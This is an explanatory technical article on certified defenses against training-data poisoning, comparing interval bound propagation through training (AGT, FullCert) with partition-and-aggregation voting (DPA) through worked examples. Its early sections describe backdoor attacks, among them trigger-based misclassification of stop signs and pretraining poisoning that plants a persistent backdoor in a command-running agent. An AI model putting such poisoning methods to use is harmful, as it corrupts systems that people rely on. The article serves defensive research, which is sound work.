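# Certified defenses against data poisoning: bound propagation through training compared with partition and aggregation

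## What does a certificate against data poisoning promise?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes, adds or removes a machine learning model's training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker does not need to break into a system, because developers gather data from web pages, product reviews and user feedback. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that opening a user account can be enough. A certified defense provides a proof, called a certificate, that no attack within a stated limit can change a stated property of the model or of one prediction.

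Some background on training helps here. A neural network is a function $f(x,\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output, and its behavior depends on a long list of numbers, the parameters $\theta$. The training program starts from some initial values, takes a small batch $B$ of examples, and measures with a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ how far the network's outputs lie from the labels $y$. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the program moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

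$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y)$$

Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step on one batch after another, for as many steps as the developer has chosen, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. A poisoned example enters the gradient sum when its batch comes up, but it also affects every later step, because later gradients depend on parameters that the example has already changed. This indirect influence causes most of the difficulty in proving anything about poisoning.

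### What attackers want

An untargeted attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. Steinhardt and colleagues built one against a classifier that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Adding poisoned reviews equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender removed outliers before training. A targeted attack leaves most predictions alone and changes a few chosen by the attacker, for instance to get one particular message past a spam filter. A backdoor attack plants behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

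In the classic example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) altered a collection of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign, onto pictures of stop signs and labeled the results as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the altered collection classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so an owner who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect it. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

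Large language models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This planted a backdoor in an agent that runs commands on a computer. The agent behaved normally without the trigger, and later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor.

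### Why testing a defense is not enough

Most defenses look for traces that known attacks leave. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists several kinds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including filters that discard suspicious training examples, algorithms that try to reconstruct the trigger, and inspections of the finished model. These defenses tend to depend on what the attack looks like. For example, trigger reconstruction generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern, and some filters that worked on image classifiers failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned examples had correct labels.

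An attacker who knows the defense can design around it. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's history as a game of "cat and mouse", in which stronger attacks quickly break each new defense. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense's success against past attacks cannot show that it will stop the next one.

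A certificate requires a limit on what the attacker can do, but not a list of specific attacks. The main part of that limit is the poisoning budget, the largest number of training examples the attacker is assumed to alter, add or remove. Methods count these changes differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. A bounded attacker may change each chosen example only slightly, for instance by shifting each pixel of an image by at most a small amount, while an unbounded attacker may replace the example with anything. Certificates usually assume the attacker has full knowledge of the data, the model and the training procedure, because a guarantee that depended on secrecy would fail once the secret got out.

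### The problem a certificate solves

Write $D$ for the training set in hand, $M(D)$ for the parameters that training produces from it, and $\mathcal{T}(D)$ for the collection of all training sets that the attacker could make out of $D$ within the budget. Let $J(\theta)$ measure how well the attack has succeeded once training ends with parameters $\theta$. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, then write the certification problem as a maximum over all those training sets:

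$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal{T}(D)} J(M(\tilde D))$$

The choice of $J$ depends on the attacker's aim. For an untargeted attack, $J$ can be the number of errors on a test set. For an attack on a single picture of a stop sign, it can be the highest score the network gives to any other class minus the score it gives to "stop". If the maximum of this difference over all attacks within the budget is below zero, none of them can change the prediction. Backdoor attacks need a $J$ that also accounts for the trigger, and not every certificate covers them.

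Trying every $\tilde D$ is infeasible except in toy cases, but a proof can make it unnecessary. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) illustrates this with a training set of 13 numbers, each labeled white or black. A very simple decision tree splits them at 10 and gives any new number the majority label on its side of the split. Nine training points lie at or below 10, and seven of those are white, so the tree labels the number 5 white. Checking by brute force whether it would still do so with up to two training points missing means training 92 trees. But splitting at 10 remains a best choice whichever two points are missing, and the white share at or below 10 can then only lie between 5/7 (two white points gone) and 1 (both black points gone). White always keeps its majority, so the label cannot change, and none of the 92 trees has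 to be trained to show this. With 1,000 training points and up to 10 removals, brute force would cover about $10^{23}$ training sets, and even more if the attacker can also insert arbitrary examples.

For a real network, nobody knows exactly how much damage the worst poisoning attack could do, but that damage can be bounded from both sides. Any attack that someone carries out gives a lower bound, and a certificate gives an upper bound. The gap between them may come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and the two bounds alone are not enough to determine which.

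A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. Practical certificates against poisoning are sound but usually incomplete, because they replace the exact set of outcomes with a larger set that is easier to compute. If such a method fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may be vulnerable or the method may be too coarse. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for gradient-based training that is both sound and complete. The method encodes the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimization problem. The paper demonstrates exact certification only for small linear models.

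Early certificates against poisoning also covered simple models. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the worst test loss of a defender who removes outliers and then fits a linear classifier. Their bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test error are close and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. It applies to average loss and gives no guarantee for any single prediction.

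Newer work often certifies predictions one at a time. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest poisoning budget for which the method proves that this prediction will not change. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model provably classifies correctly under every attack within the budget. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 90 predictions have a certified radius of at least 5, its certified accuracy at a budget of 5 is 60%.

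Levine and Feizi (2020) note in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately against each test input. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all of them, and the poison that flips one prediction may not change another. Accuracy under any single attack within the budget can therefore be higher than the certified accuracy, but never lower.

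### Certifying data that someone may already have poisoned

An obvious objection is that the training set may already be poisoned. The definitions describe what an attacker could do to a given set $D$, but a developer who worries about poisoning can't assume that $D$ is clean. If it isn't, proving that *further* tampering would do no harm seems useless.

A developer can use a certificate even if the training set in hand is already poisoned. If the attacker altered at most $n$ examples, the clean training set, which the developer has never seen, differs from the one in hand by at most $n$ examples. A certificate that covers every training set within that distance therefore covers the clean one, so the prediction is the same as clean data would have given. Drews and colleagues describe a developer who suspects that an attacker contributed 10 training points but does not know which. The developer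 certifies the prediction against the removal of any 10 points. If the proof succeeds, the prediction does not depend on whether the attack took place.

The proof must cover the reverse of whatever the attacker did. If the attacker added examples, the clean set is the current one minus some points, so the certificate must cover removals, and if the attacker deleted examples, it must cover additions. Levine and Feizi avoid the issue by measuring the distance between two training sets as the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other, which is the same in both directions.

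In methods that fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, "the prediction clean data would have given" means the prediction from a clean run with the same starting parameters and order. A condition that matters more in practice is that the attack stays within the budget, which the proof assumes but does not check. If the developer certifies against 10 poisoned examples and the attacker inserted 50, the theorem is still true but does not apply. Someone has to justify the budget on other grounds, such as how the data was collected and who could have contributed to it.

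A stable prediction can still be wrong. The definition that Drews and colleagues use requires only that the label stay the same across all the training sets the attacker could produce. A classifier that ignores its training data and labels every picture "stop" meets this requirement, with an unlimited certified radius on every input. More realistically, a model that misreads a sign after training on clean data may be certified to give the same wrong label after poisoning. Certified accuracy is the usual measure because it counts only predictions that are both stable and correct, but computing it requires test inputs whose true labels are known. For a new input in deployment, a developer gets only the guarantee of stability.

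### Two ways to get a proof

The first family of methods, bound propagation, produces a certificate by carrying bounds on the parameters through every step of training. The main method is Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues. In its simplest form, it keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, which together form the parameter interval. The two limits start out equal because the attacker can't influence the initial values. At each step, AGT calculates how far the attacker could push the update, through poison in the current batch and the effects of poison in earlier ones, and widens the interval accordingly. When training ends, the interval contains every model the attacker could have caused, along with many that no attack could produce. The method then looks for the worst model in the interval. Because the interval contains every reachable model, the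 result is at least as bad as the worst the attacker could cause, as soundness requires.

The other family, partition and aggregation, changes how the model is built. These methods divide the training set into separate shards, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every prediction. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi, is the standard version. It assigns each example to a shard based only on that example, so inserting or deleting one example changes one shard and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class leads by a wide enough margin, a few poisoned examples cannot overturn it, no matter what they contain. This certificate requires no analysis of how any single model is trained. Related methods draw the training subsets at random or add noise to the data, and many of their certificates hold only with high probability.

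The main difference is what the proof is about. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, which presented AGT for poisoning, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) state that their goal is to analyze algorithms as they stand, "not to produce a robust learning algorithm." The developer trains an ordinary network while AGT computes bounds alongside. Against an unbounded attacker, the training needs one change, a cap on how much any single example can contribute to an update. If the bounds are too loose to prove anything, the developer still has the same network with the same accuracy.

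DPA requires the developer to replace the single network with an ensemble designed to make the proof easy. Each member trains on only a fraction of the data, which can lower accuracy even if nobody attacks. In return, the developer can compute a certificate directly from the vote count, even when the members are deep networks whose training nobody could bound tightly. The certificate covers only the ensemble, not a single network trained on the same data in the usual way.

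## How does bounding the training trajectory certify a model?

Training is a long chain of simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications. If a program has bounds on an operation's inputs, it can compute bounds on the output, pass those to the next operation, and continue to the end of training. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) does this for gradient descent. The lower and upper ends of its parameter interval are $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$.

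A parameter interval $[\theta_L,\theta_U]$ is valid if it contains $M(\tilde D)$ for every training set $\tilde D$ in $\mathcal{T}(D)$, the collection of training sets that the attacker could produce. Sosnin and colleagues prove that a valid interval limits how well any attack can succeed:

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal{T}(D)} J(M(\tilde D))\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in[\theta_L,\theta_U]} J(\theta)$$

This holds because the interval contains the parameters that the worst training set produces. The maximum on the right is taken over a single interval, and methods for bounding a network's behavior over such an interval already existed. The remaining problem is to find an interval that is valid and narrow enough to be useful.

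### Calculating with intervals

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. The rules for sums and differences are:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d],\qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c]$$

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. For example, $[-1,2]\times[3,4]=[-4,8]$. A function that never decreases only has to be evaluated at the two endpoints. One such function is ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

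Networks multiply large matrices, and comparing four products for every pair of entries would be slow. A faster rule, Rump's algorithm, describes an interval by its center $m$ and its radius $r$. The product $C$ of two interval matrices $A$ and $B$ then has

$$m_C=m_A m_B,\qquad r_C=(|m_A|+r_A)\,r_B+r_A\,|m_B|$$

This takes at most four times the work of an ordinary matrix product, but the result can be a little too wide. For the two intervals above, it gives $[-4.5,8]$ instead of $[-4,8]$.

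Interval arithmetic has a more serious weakness: it ignores how quantities depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2, then $x-x$ is zero, but the subtraction rule gives $[-1,1]$, as if the two copies of $x$ could take different values. This interval is sound because it contains zero, but it is much too wide. The extra width matters a great deal in training, where every update subtracts from $\theta$ a gradient that depends on $\theta$.

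### One step of training

A bounded attacker may alter up to $n$ of the $b$ examples in a batch, moving each input feature by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. Before the first step, the lower and upper parameter bounds, $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$, both equal the initial parameters.

AGT first computes two intervals for the gradient of each example. The interval $[\delta_L^{(i)},\delta_U^{(i)}]$ contains the gradient of example $i$ as it appears in the training set, for every $\theta$ in the current parameter interval, so it accounts only for poison in earlier batches. The wider interval $[\tilde\delta_L^{(i)},\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}]$ also accounts for every change the attacker could make to example $i$ at the current step.

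AGT computes these intervals by following the steps of ordinary training. In the forward pass, each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies ReLU. AGT does this with intervals to get an interval for the network's output $\hat y$. It then bounds the derivative of the loss. For the squared error, this is $2(\hat y-y)$, so one interval subtraction is enough. In the backward pass, AGT multiplies the interval for this derivative by the interval weights of each layer in turn, from the last layer to the first. The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so if the interval for a neuron's input includes both, AGT uses $[0,1]$. To bound the gradient for each weight, AGT multiplies the interval for the backward signal at that weight by the interval for the activation that enters it. Finding the exact range of each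 gradient would be NP-hard in general, so AGT computes an interval that contains the range but may be wider.

The next task is to bound the average gradient of the batch, $\Delta\theta$. Adding up the wider intervals for all $b$ examples would be sound, but it would treat the entire batch as poisoned. AGT uses the fact that only $n$ examples can change. Its limits on the sum of the gradients, which is $b$ times the average, are:

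$$b\,\Delta\theta_U=\sum_i\delta_U^{(i)}+\operatorname{SEMax}_n\{\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}\}$$

$$b\,\Delta\theta_L=\sum_i\delta_L^{(i)}+\operatorname{SEMin}_n\{\tilde\delta_L^{(i)}-\delta_L^{(i)}\}$$

The difference $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}$ is the most that new poison in example $i$ could add to the upper limit. For each parameter separately, SEMax sorts these differences and adds up the $n$ largest. SEMin adds up the $n$ smallest, which are the most negative.

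Finally, AGT moves both ends of the parameter interval:

$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-\alpha\,\Delta\theta_U,\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-\alpha\,\Delta\theta_L$$

Because the update is a subtraction, the lowest new value comes from the lowest old value and the largest gradient, and the highest new value comes from the highest old value and the smallest gradient.

The interval stays valid by induction. At the start, it contains only the initial parameters. If it is valid before a step, the attacker's parameters lie between $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$, their average gradient lies between $\Delta\theta_L$ and $\Delta\theta_U$, and the new interval covers every combination of the two. The same argument works for other gradient-based training rules, including those with momentum and Adam.

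The guarantee depends on three assumptions (Sosnin et al., 2025). The clean and poisoned runs must start from the same initial parameters, go through the data in the same order, and use the same hyperparameters (such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps). The attacker may know all of these but can't change them. The third assumption is easy to break in practice. A developer who tries several learning rates on possibly poisoned data and keeps the best one gives the attacker some influence over the learning rate, which the proof doesn't cover. Because the order is fixed, deleting an example makes its batch smaller and leaves the later batches unchanged. The assumptions can be relaxed, for instance by taking the worst case over the whole dataset at each step instead of over one batch, but the bounds become looser and take longer to compute.

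AGT also lets the attacker alter a new choice of $n$ examples in every batch, which is more freedom than the poisoning budget requires. A certificate for $n$ examples per batch therefore covers any attack on $n$ examples in the whole dataset, even if all of them land in the same batch. Tracking which examples the attacker has already altered would give tighter bounds, but the simple recursion above does not record this.

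### Attackers who can insert anything

For an unbounded attacker, the interval $[\tilde\delta_L^{(i)},\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}]$ has no finite ends, because a single example could move the parameters arbitrarily far in one step. In a simple regression model, an example with a label of one million can produce a gradient of around minus one million, and a larger label produces a gradient that is larger in magnitude.

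The remedy is to change the training rule slightly. The operation $\operatorname{Clip}_\kappa$ cuts off every component of an example's gradient at $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and leaves values within that range unchanged. Whatever the attacker inserts, each inserted example then adds at most $\kappa$ to the sum for any parameter. The limits on the sum of the gradients become

$$b\,\Delta\theta_L=\operatorname{SEMin}_{b-n}\{\delta_L^{(i)}\}-n\kappa,\qquad b\,\Delta\theta_U=\operatorname{SEMax}_{b-n}\{\delta_U^{(i)}\}+n\kappa$$

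where $\delta_L^{(i)}$ and $\delta_U^{(i)}$ now bound the clipped gradients. For the upper limit, the formula throws out the $n$ examples with the smallest gradients, keeps the other $b-n$, and puts in $n$ new examples that each contribute the maximum of $\kappa$.

Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker can only delete examples, because all the remaining gradients come from data the developer can see. The upper limit is then the average of the $b-n$ largest values of $\delta_U^{(i)}$, and the lower limit is the average of the $b-n$ smallest values of $\delta_L^{(i)}$.

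Clipping is already common in differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. Developers usually do this by shrinking the whole gradient vector if it is too long, but AGT clips each component separately because that works better with intervals. The developer has to train the actual model with the same clipping, since the bounds would otherwise describe a different training process.

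### From an interval to a certified prediction

After training, AGT runs one more forward pass on a test input, allowing the parameters to lie anywhere in the final interval. This gives lower and upper limits on the score of each class. If the lower limit for the predicted class is above the upper limit for every other class, every model in the interval makes the same prediction, so the prediction is certified.

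Suppose the score for "stop" lies between 2.1 and 3.4 and the score for "speed limit" lies between −0.5 and 1.8. The network then outputs "stop" whatever the attacker did. If the upper limit for "speed limit" were 2.3, the ranges would overlap and the test would fail. Even then, there might be no successful attack, because the parameters that maximize the "speed limit" score may not be the ones that minimize the "stop" score.

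To compute certified accuracy, AGT repeats the check for each test input and counts the correct predictions that pass.

### A model with one parameter

A small example shows how the calculation works and where it goes wrong. The model is $f(x)=\theta x$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$. The four training examples all have $x=1$ and $y=1$, and every batch contains all four. The learning rate is 0.5 and $\theta$ starts at 0. The attacker may change one label by up to 1, to any value between 0 and 2.

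The gradient for one example is $\theta-y$, and the average gradient is $\theta-\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average label. The attacker can put $\bar y$ anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25 by moving one label out of four. The AGT formulas give the same limits. Altering one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1, so $\Delta\theta_U=\tfrac14(1+4(\theta_U-1))=\theta_U-0.75$ and $\Delta\theta_L=\theta_L-1.25$.

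| Step | Clean $\theta$ | Values the attacker can reach | True width | Interval from AGT | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.563 to 0.938 | 0.375 | 0.438 to 1.063 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.656 to 1.094 | 0.4375 | 0.281 to 1.469 | 1.1875 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.703 to 1.172 | 0.46875 | −0.078 to 1.953 | 2.03125 |

After the first step, the computed interval is exact. From then on, the two widths follow different rules. To find the true one, collect the terms in $\theta$:

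$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-0.5(\theta_t-\bar y)=0.5\,\theta_t+0.5\,\bar y$$

Each step halves the existing width and adds 0.25 for the uncertain label, so $w_t=0.5(1-0.5^t)$, which tends to 0.5. In the limit, the attacker can't move $\theta$ outside the range from 0.75 to 1.25.

Interval arithmetic does not collect terms. It works out the range of the gradient, which has width $w_t+0.5$, and then subtracts it from $\theta$ as if the two had nothing to do with each other. Widths add up in a subtraction, so

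$$w_{t+1}=w_t+0.5(w_t+0.5)=1.5\,w_t+0.25$$

and $w_t=0.5(1.5^t-1)$, which grows without limit. After ten steps, the computed width is about 28, while the true width is still just under 0.5. In reality, a high value of $\theta$ produces a high gradient, which pulls $\theta$ back down. The interval calculation combines the highest $\theta$ with the gradient that belongs to the lowest $\theta$, so the pull toward the optimum disappears, and the same term that should shrink the interval makes it wider.

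Suppose the model classifies an input by the sign of $f(x)$, and the test input is $x=1$. After three steps, the whole interval is positive, so AGT certifies the prediction. After four steps, the interval includes negative numbers, so AGT can no longer certify the prediction, even though no attack can bring $\theta$ below 0.70 at that point.

Collecting the terms by hand solves the problem in this example, but it generally isn't possible in a neural network, where the gradient depends on the parameters in a much more complicated way. An alternative is to use a representation that tracks shared causes of uncertainty. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) runs gradient descent on zonotopes, which describe each uncertain quantity as a number plus multiples of shared symbols that lie between −1 and 1. Here, the average label would be $1+0.25e$, where $e$ represents the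 attacker's choice. After steps one, two and three, the parameter is $0.5+0.125e$, $0.75+0.1875e$ and $0.875+0.21875e$. Because the label and the parameter use the same $e$, their terms combine and the widths are exact.

If the inputs are uncertain as well, training with zonotopes multiplies symbols together, and the exact expressions grow exponentially with the number of steps. Simplifying them after each step keeps them short but adds error, and Zhu and colleagues show a case in which this error again makes the bounds diverge. They found a way of simplifying for which the bounds provably converge in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. Their method covers linear models, not neural networks.

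### Two ways to bound the forward pass

AGT needs bounds on the network's output at every training step and again for every test input. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which carries intervals through the layers from input to output. Researchers developed it for attacks that make small changes to the input of a trained model, whose weights are fixed. In that setting, a layer with weights $W$ turns a box of inputs with center $x_0$ and radius $\epsilon$ into a box with center $Wx_0$ and radius $|W|\epsilon$ (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). In AGT the weights are intervals too, so each layer multiplies one interval by another.

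The other method, CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), encloses each activation function between two straight lines. For example, if the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3, the output is never above $0.75(z+1)$ and never below $z$. CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, layer by layer, until it has a linear formula in the network's input alone. Contributions from the same input can cancel during this substitution.

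Suppose an input between 1 and 2 feeds two ReLU neurons, each with weight 1, and the network outputs the first neuron minus the second. The true output is always 0. Interval propagation gives each neuron the range $[1,2]$ and the output the range $[-1,1]$. CROWN works backward from the output, computes the input's total coefficient as $1-1=0$, and gets the exact output of 0.

With fixed weights, the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which of the two lines CROWN uses. An upper bound on the output requires the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. When the weights are intervals, the coefficient is also an interval and may contain zero, so its sign can be undetermined. Sosnin and colleagues extend CROWN to interval weights by replacing the lines with constant bounds on the neuron's value wherever the sign is undetermined.

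Even when every sign is known, working backward, as CROWN does, can give looser bounds than interval propagation. Suppose two inputs both equal 1 and a ReLU neuron weights them by 2 and −1, so the neuron's value is 1. If the output weight can be anything in $[1,3]$, so can the output, and interval propagation finds exactly that range. CROWN first multiplies the output weight by the earlier weights, which gives a coefficient in $[2,6]$ for the first input and $[-3,-1]$ for the second. Adding these gives $[-1,5]$. This range is too wide because the output weight now appears in both coefficients, and interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent.

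The way a product of interval matrices is grouped affects the width of the result, although grouping makes no difference with ordinary matrices. The better grouping depends on where the uncertainty lies. In experiments, CROWN tended to be tighter for deeper networks and interval propagation for shallow, wide ones. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both and keep the tighter limit in each place. For the backward pass they use only intervals, because linear bounds fit the gradients of common loss functions poorly.

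### FullCert: small changes to every example

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) works on the same principle but assumes a different attacker, who can alter every training example as long as no input feature moves by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. The attacker can also change the test input by up to $\epsilon'$ per feature. Because the number of poisoned examples is unlimited, FullCert does not need SEMax or SEMin. It turns each training input into a small box and propagates intervals through the forward pass, the loss and the backward pass to obtain an interval for every parameter. At test time, it runs the box around the test input through the network with these interval parameters. If every possible output gives the correct class, no combination of poisoning and test-time tampering within the limits could have caused an error.

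Standard machine learning libraries compute gradients automatically, but they require each parameter to be one number, so Lorenz and colleagues wrote a library, BoundFlow, that trains networks whose parameters are intervals. They also derived bounds that avoid numerical overflow for the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. The theorem's guarantee does not strictly hold for the program, because ordinary floating-point rounding can make the computed intervals too narrow, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

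FullCert reports results on two small problems with two classes each. Two-Moons is an artificial dataset of points in two interleaving half circles, and MNIST 1/7 contains handwritten ones and sevens. With $\epsilon=\epsilon'=0.001$ on Two-Moons, a network trained from scratch reached a certified accuracy of 75%. On MNIST 1/7, with a limit of 0.0001, it reached 60%, where guessing would give an ordinary accuracy of about 50%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest difference between two gray levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker limited to such small changes is very weak, even if they can alter every image. Certified accuracy rose when the network first trained on 100 clean examples, because it then started closer to its final state, but this requires data the developer can trust.

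Lorenz and colleagues also analyzed when training with intervals breaks down, in a simplified setting with a single optimum and the full dataset in every batch. The radius of the parameter interval can only grow, because each subtraction adds the gradient's radius, times the learning rate, to the parameters' radius. The bounds begin to diverge once the interval contains the optimum, because the gradient can then point either way. The same happens in the one-parameter example, where the lower limit rises from 0 to 0.375 and then to 0.438 in the first two steps. By then the interval contains the clean optimum of 1, and the lower limit falls to 0.281 in the third step.

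### Where the looseness comes from

The number of training steps matters most in the one-parameter example, where each step multiplies the computed width by at least 1.5. Lorenz and colleagues recommend few steps and a small learning rate. These can conflict, because a smaller learning rate slows the growth per step but requires more steps. In the example, lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the steps needed to bring the clean $\theta$ to about 0.875 from three to 20, and the computed width at that point rises from 1.19 to 2.86.

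Larger batches narrow the interval because they dilute the poison. If the attacker can alter one label in a batch of $b$ examples, the computed width in the example becomes $(2/b)(1.5^t-1)$. With 400 examples instead of four, the interval is 100 times narrower at every step. But the growth factor is still 1.5, so the larger batch delays reaching any given width by only about ten or eleven steps. This is why AGT often needs larger batches and fewer passes through the data than developers normally use. In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues put all 60,000 MNIST training images into each batch and made just three updates.

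Depth loosens the bounds, much as additional training steps do. Each layer multiplies intervals by intervals, and the bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. This happens in both the forward and backward passes, and the looser gradient bounds then widen the weight intervals for the next step.

SEMax and SEMin introduce another error by choosing the worst $n$ examples separately for each parameter. Suppose $n=1$, and one example can push the first parameter by 3 without moving the second, while another example can do the reverse. A real attacker has to pick one of them, but AGT allows a push of 3 on both parameters at once. With thousands of parameters, the computed interval can combine the effects of thousands of different choices of poisoned examples, no two of which could happen together.

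Classification with many classes is harder to bound than regression or binary classification. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the predicted class probabilities. Interval arithmetic computes an upper limit for each probability separately, by combining the highest score for that class with the lowest scores for all the others. With ten classes and scores between −1 and 1, each upper limit is about 0.45, so the limits add up to about 4.5, although the true probabilities add up to 1. A binary classifier can avoid this problem by using a single output.

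The width of the bounds also depends on the kind of poisoning. In a two-class problem, flipping a label changes it by a full unit, while a bounded change to an input may be tiny. On a version of the half-moons dataset, Sosnin and colleagues found that five flipped labels per batch widened the bounds about as much as 200 slightly altered inputs. In regression, when labels and inputs can change by the same amount, altered inputs widen the bounds more, because they affect both the forward and backward passes, while altered labels affect only the backward pass.

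The combined effect can be measured on problems small enough for an exact calculation. Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with ten parameters on 128 points for 14 steps and let the attacker flip one label. Interval arithmetic gave a total width of 339.7 over all the parameters. Mixed-integer programming, which is much slower but tracks the links between steps, gave 15.3, and trying every possible flip confirmed that real attacks reach those limits. More than 95% of the width from interval arithmetic was therefore due to the method rather than the attacker.

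## How does voting among separately trained models certify a prediction?

AGT's bounds loosen because a poisoned example affects every later step of training. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) trains many separate models and uses each example in only one of them, so a proof only requires counting how many models the attacker could have affected.

### Building the ensemble

DPA first divides the training set into $k$ shards. A hash function turns each example into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing that number by $k$ determines the shard. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With 250 shards, an image whose pixel values add up to 100,007 goes to shard 7.

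Other hash functions work too, as long as the result depends only on the example itself, because inserting an example then doesn't move any other example to a different shard. If the developer instead cut the training file into 250 consecutive blocks, inserting one example at the top would push another example across every boundary and change all 250 blocks. An attacker who knows the hash can still steer poisoned examples into shards of their choice, but the certificate holds even then.

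The developer then trains one model on each shard. Training must be deterministic, so that the same shard always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed, using the shard's number as the seed so that the models' mistakes are less alike. No model may depend on examples from another shard. Levine and Feizi started with training code that normalized images using constants computed from the whole training set, so a single poisoned image could have altered every model slightly. They computed the constants separately for each shard instead. Tuning the learning rate on the full training set would create the same problem.

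The models then vote on each new input, and ties go to the class with the lower number.

### Deriving the certified radius

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. Each insertion or deletion affects one shard and therefore at most one vote, so $r$ changes affect at most $r$ votes.

The attacker gains most by moving a vote from $c$ to $c'$, which narrows the gap by two. In the worst case, $c$ ends up with $n_c-r$ votes and $c'$ with $n_{c'}+r$. The winner therefore stays ahead of $c'$ if

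$$n_c-r\;\ge\;n_{c'}+r+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$$

The last term is 1 if $c'$ has the lower number, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for $r$ and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Suppose 150 of 250 models vote for the winner, 70 vote for the runner-up and the other 30 vote for other classes. The gap is 80, so moving 40 votes from the winner to the runner-up produces a tie at 110 each. If the tie-break favors the winner, the prediction stays the same and the radius is 40. If it favors the runner-up, those 40 votes change the prediction, so the radius is $\lfloor 79/2\rfloor=39$. The attacker could also move some of the other 30 votes to the runner-up, but each would narrow the gap by one instead of two.

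The radius is measured in insertions and deletions. Replacing one example with another takes one deletion and one insertion and can affect two shards, so a radius of 40 covers 20 arbitrary replacements. Even a unanimous vote can't give a radius above $k/2$, which is 125 here.

### Why the proof ignores the models' internals

This derivation does not use layers, gradients or loss functions, so it also applies to decision trees. The training procedure affects the radius only by changing how the models vote.

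This generality makes the guarantee conservative. The proof uses no information about how strongly one example can influence a model, so it treats any shard the attacker touches as completely lost. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so each of 250 shards holds about 200. One bad image in 200 may well leave a model's vote unchanged, but DPA counts that vote as lost anyway. However, a thousand poisoned images in the same shard can still change only one vote. The guarantee therefore depends on how many shards the attacker touches, and the number of poisoned examples matters only because it limits that number.

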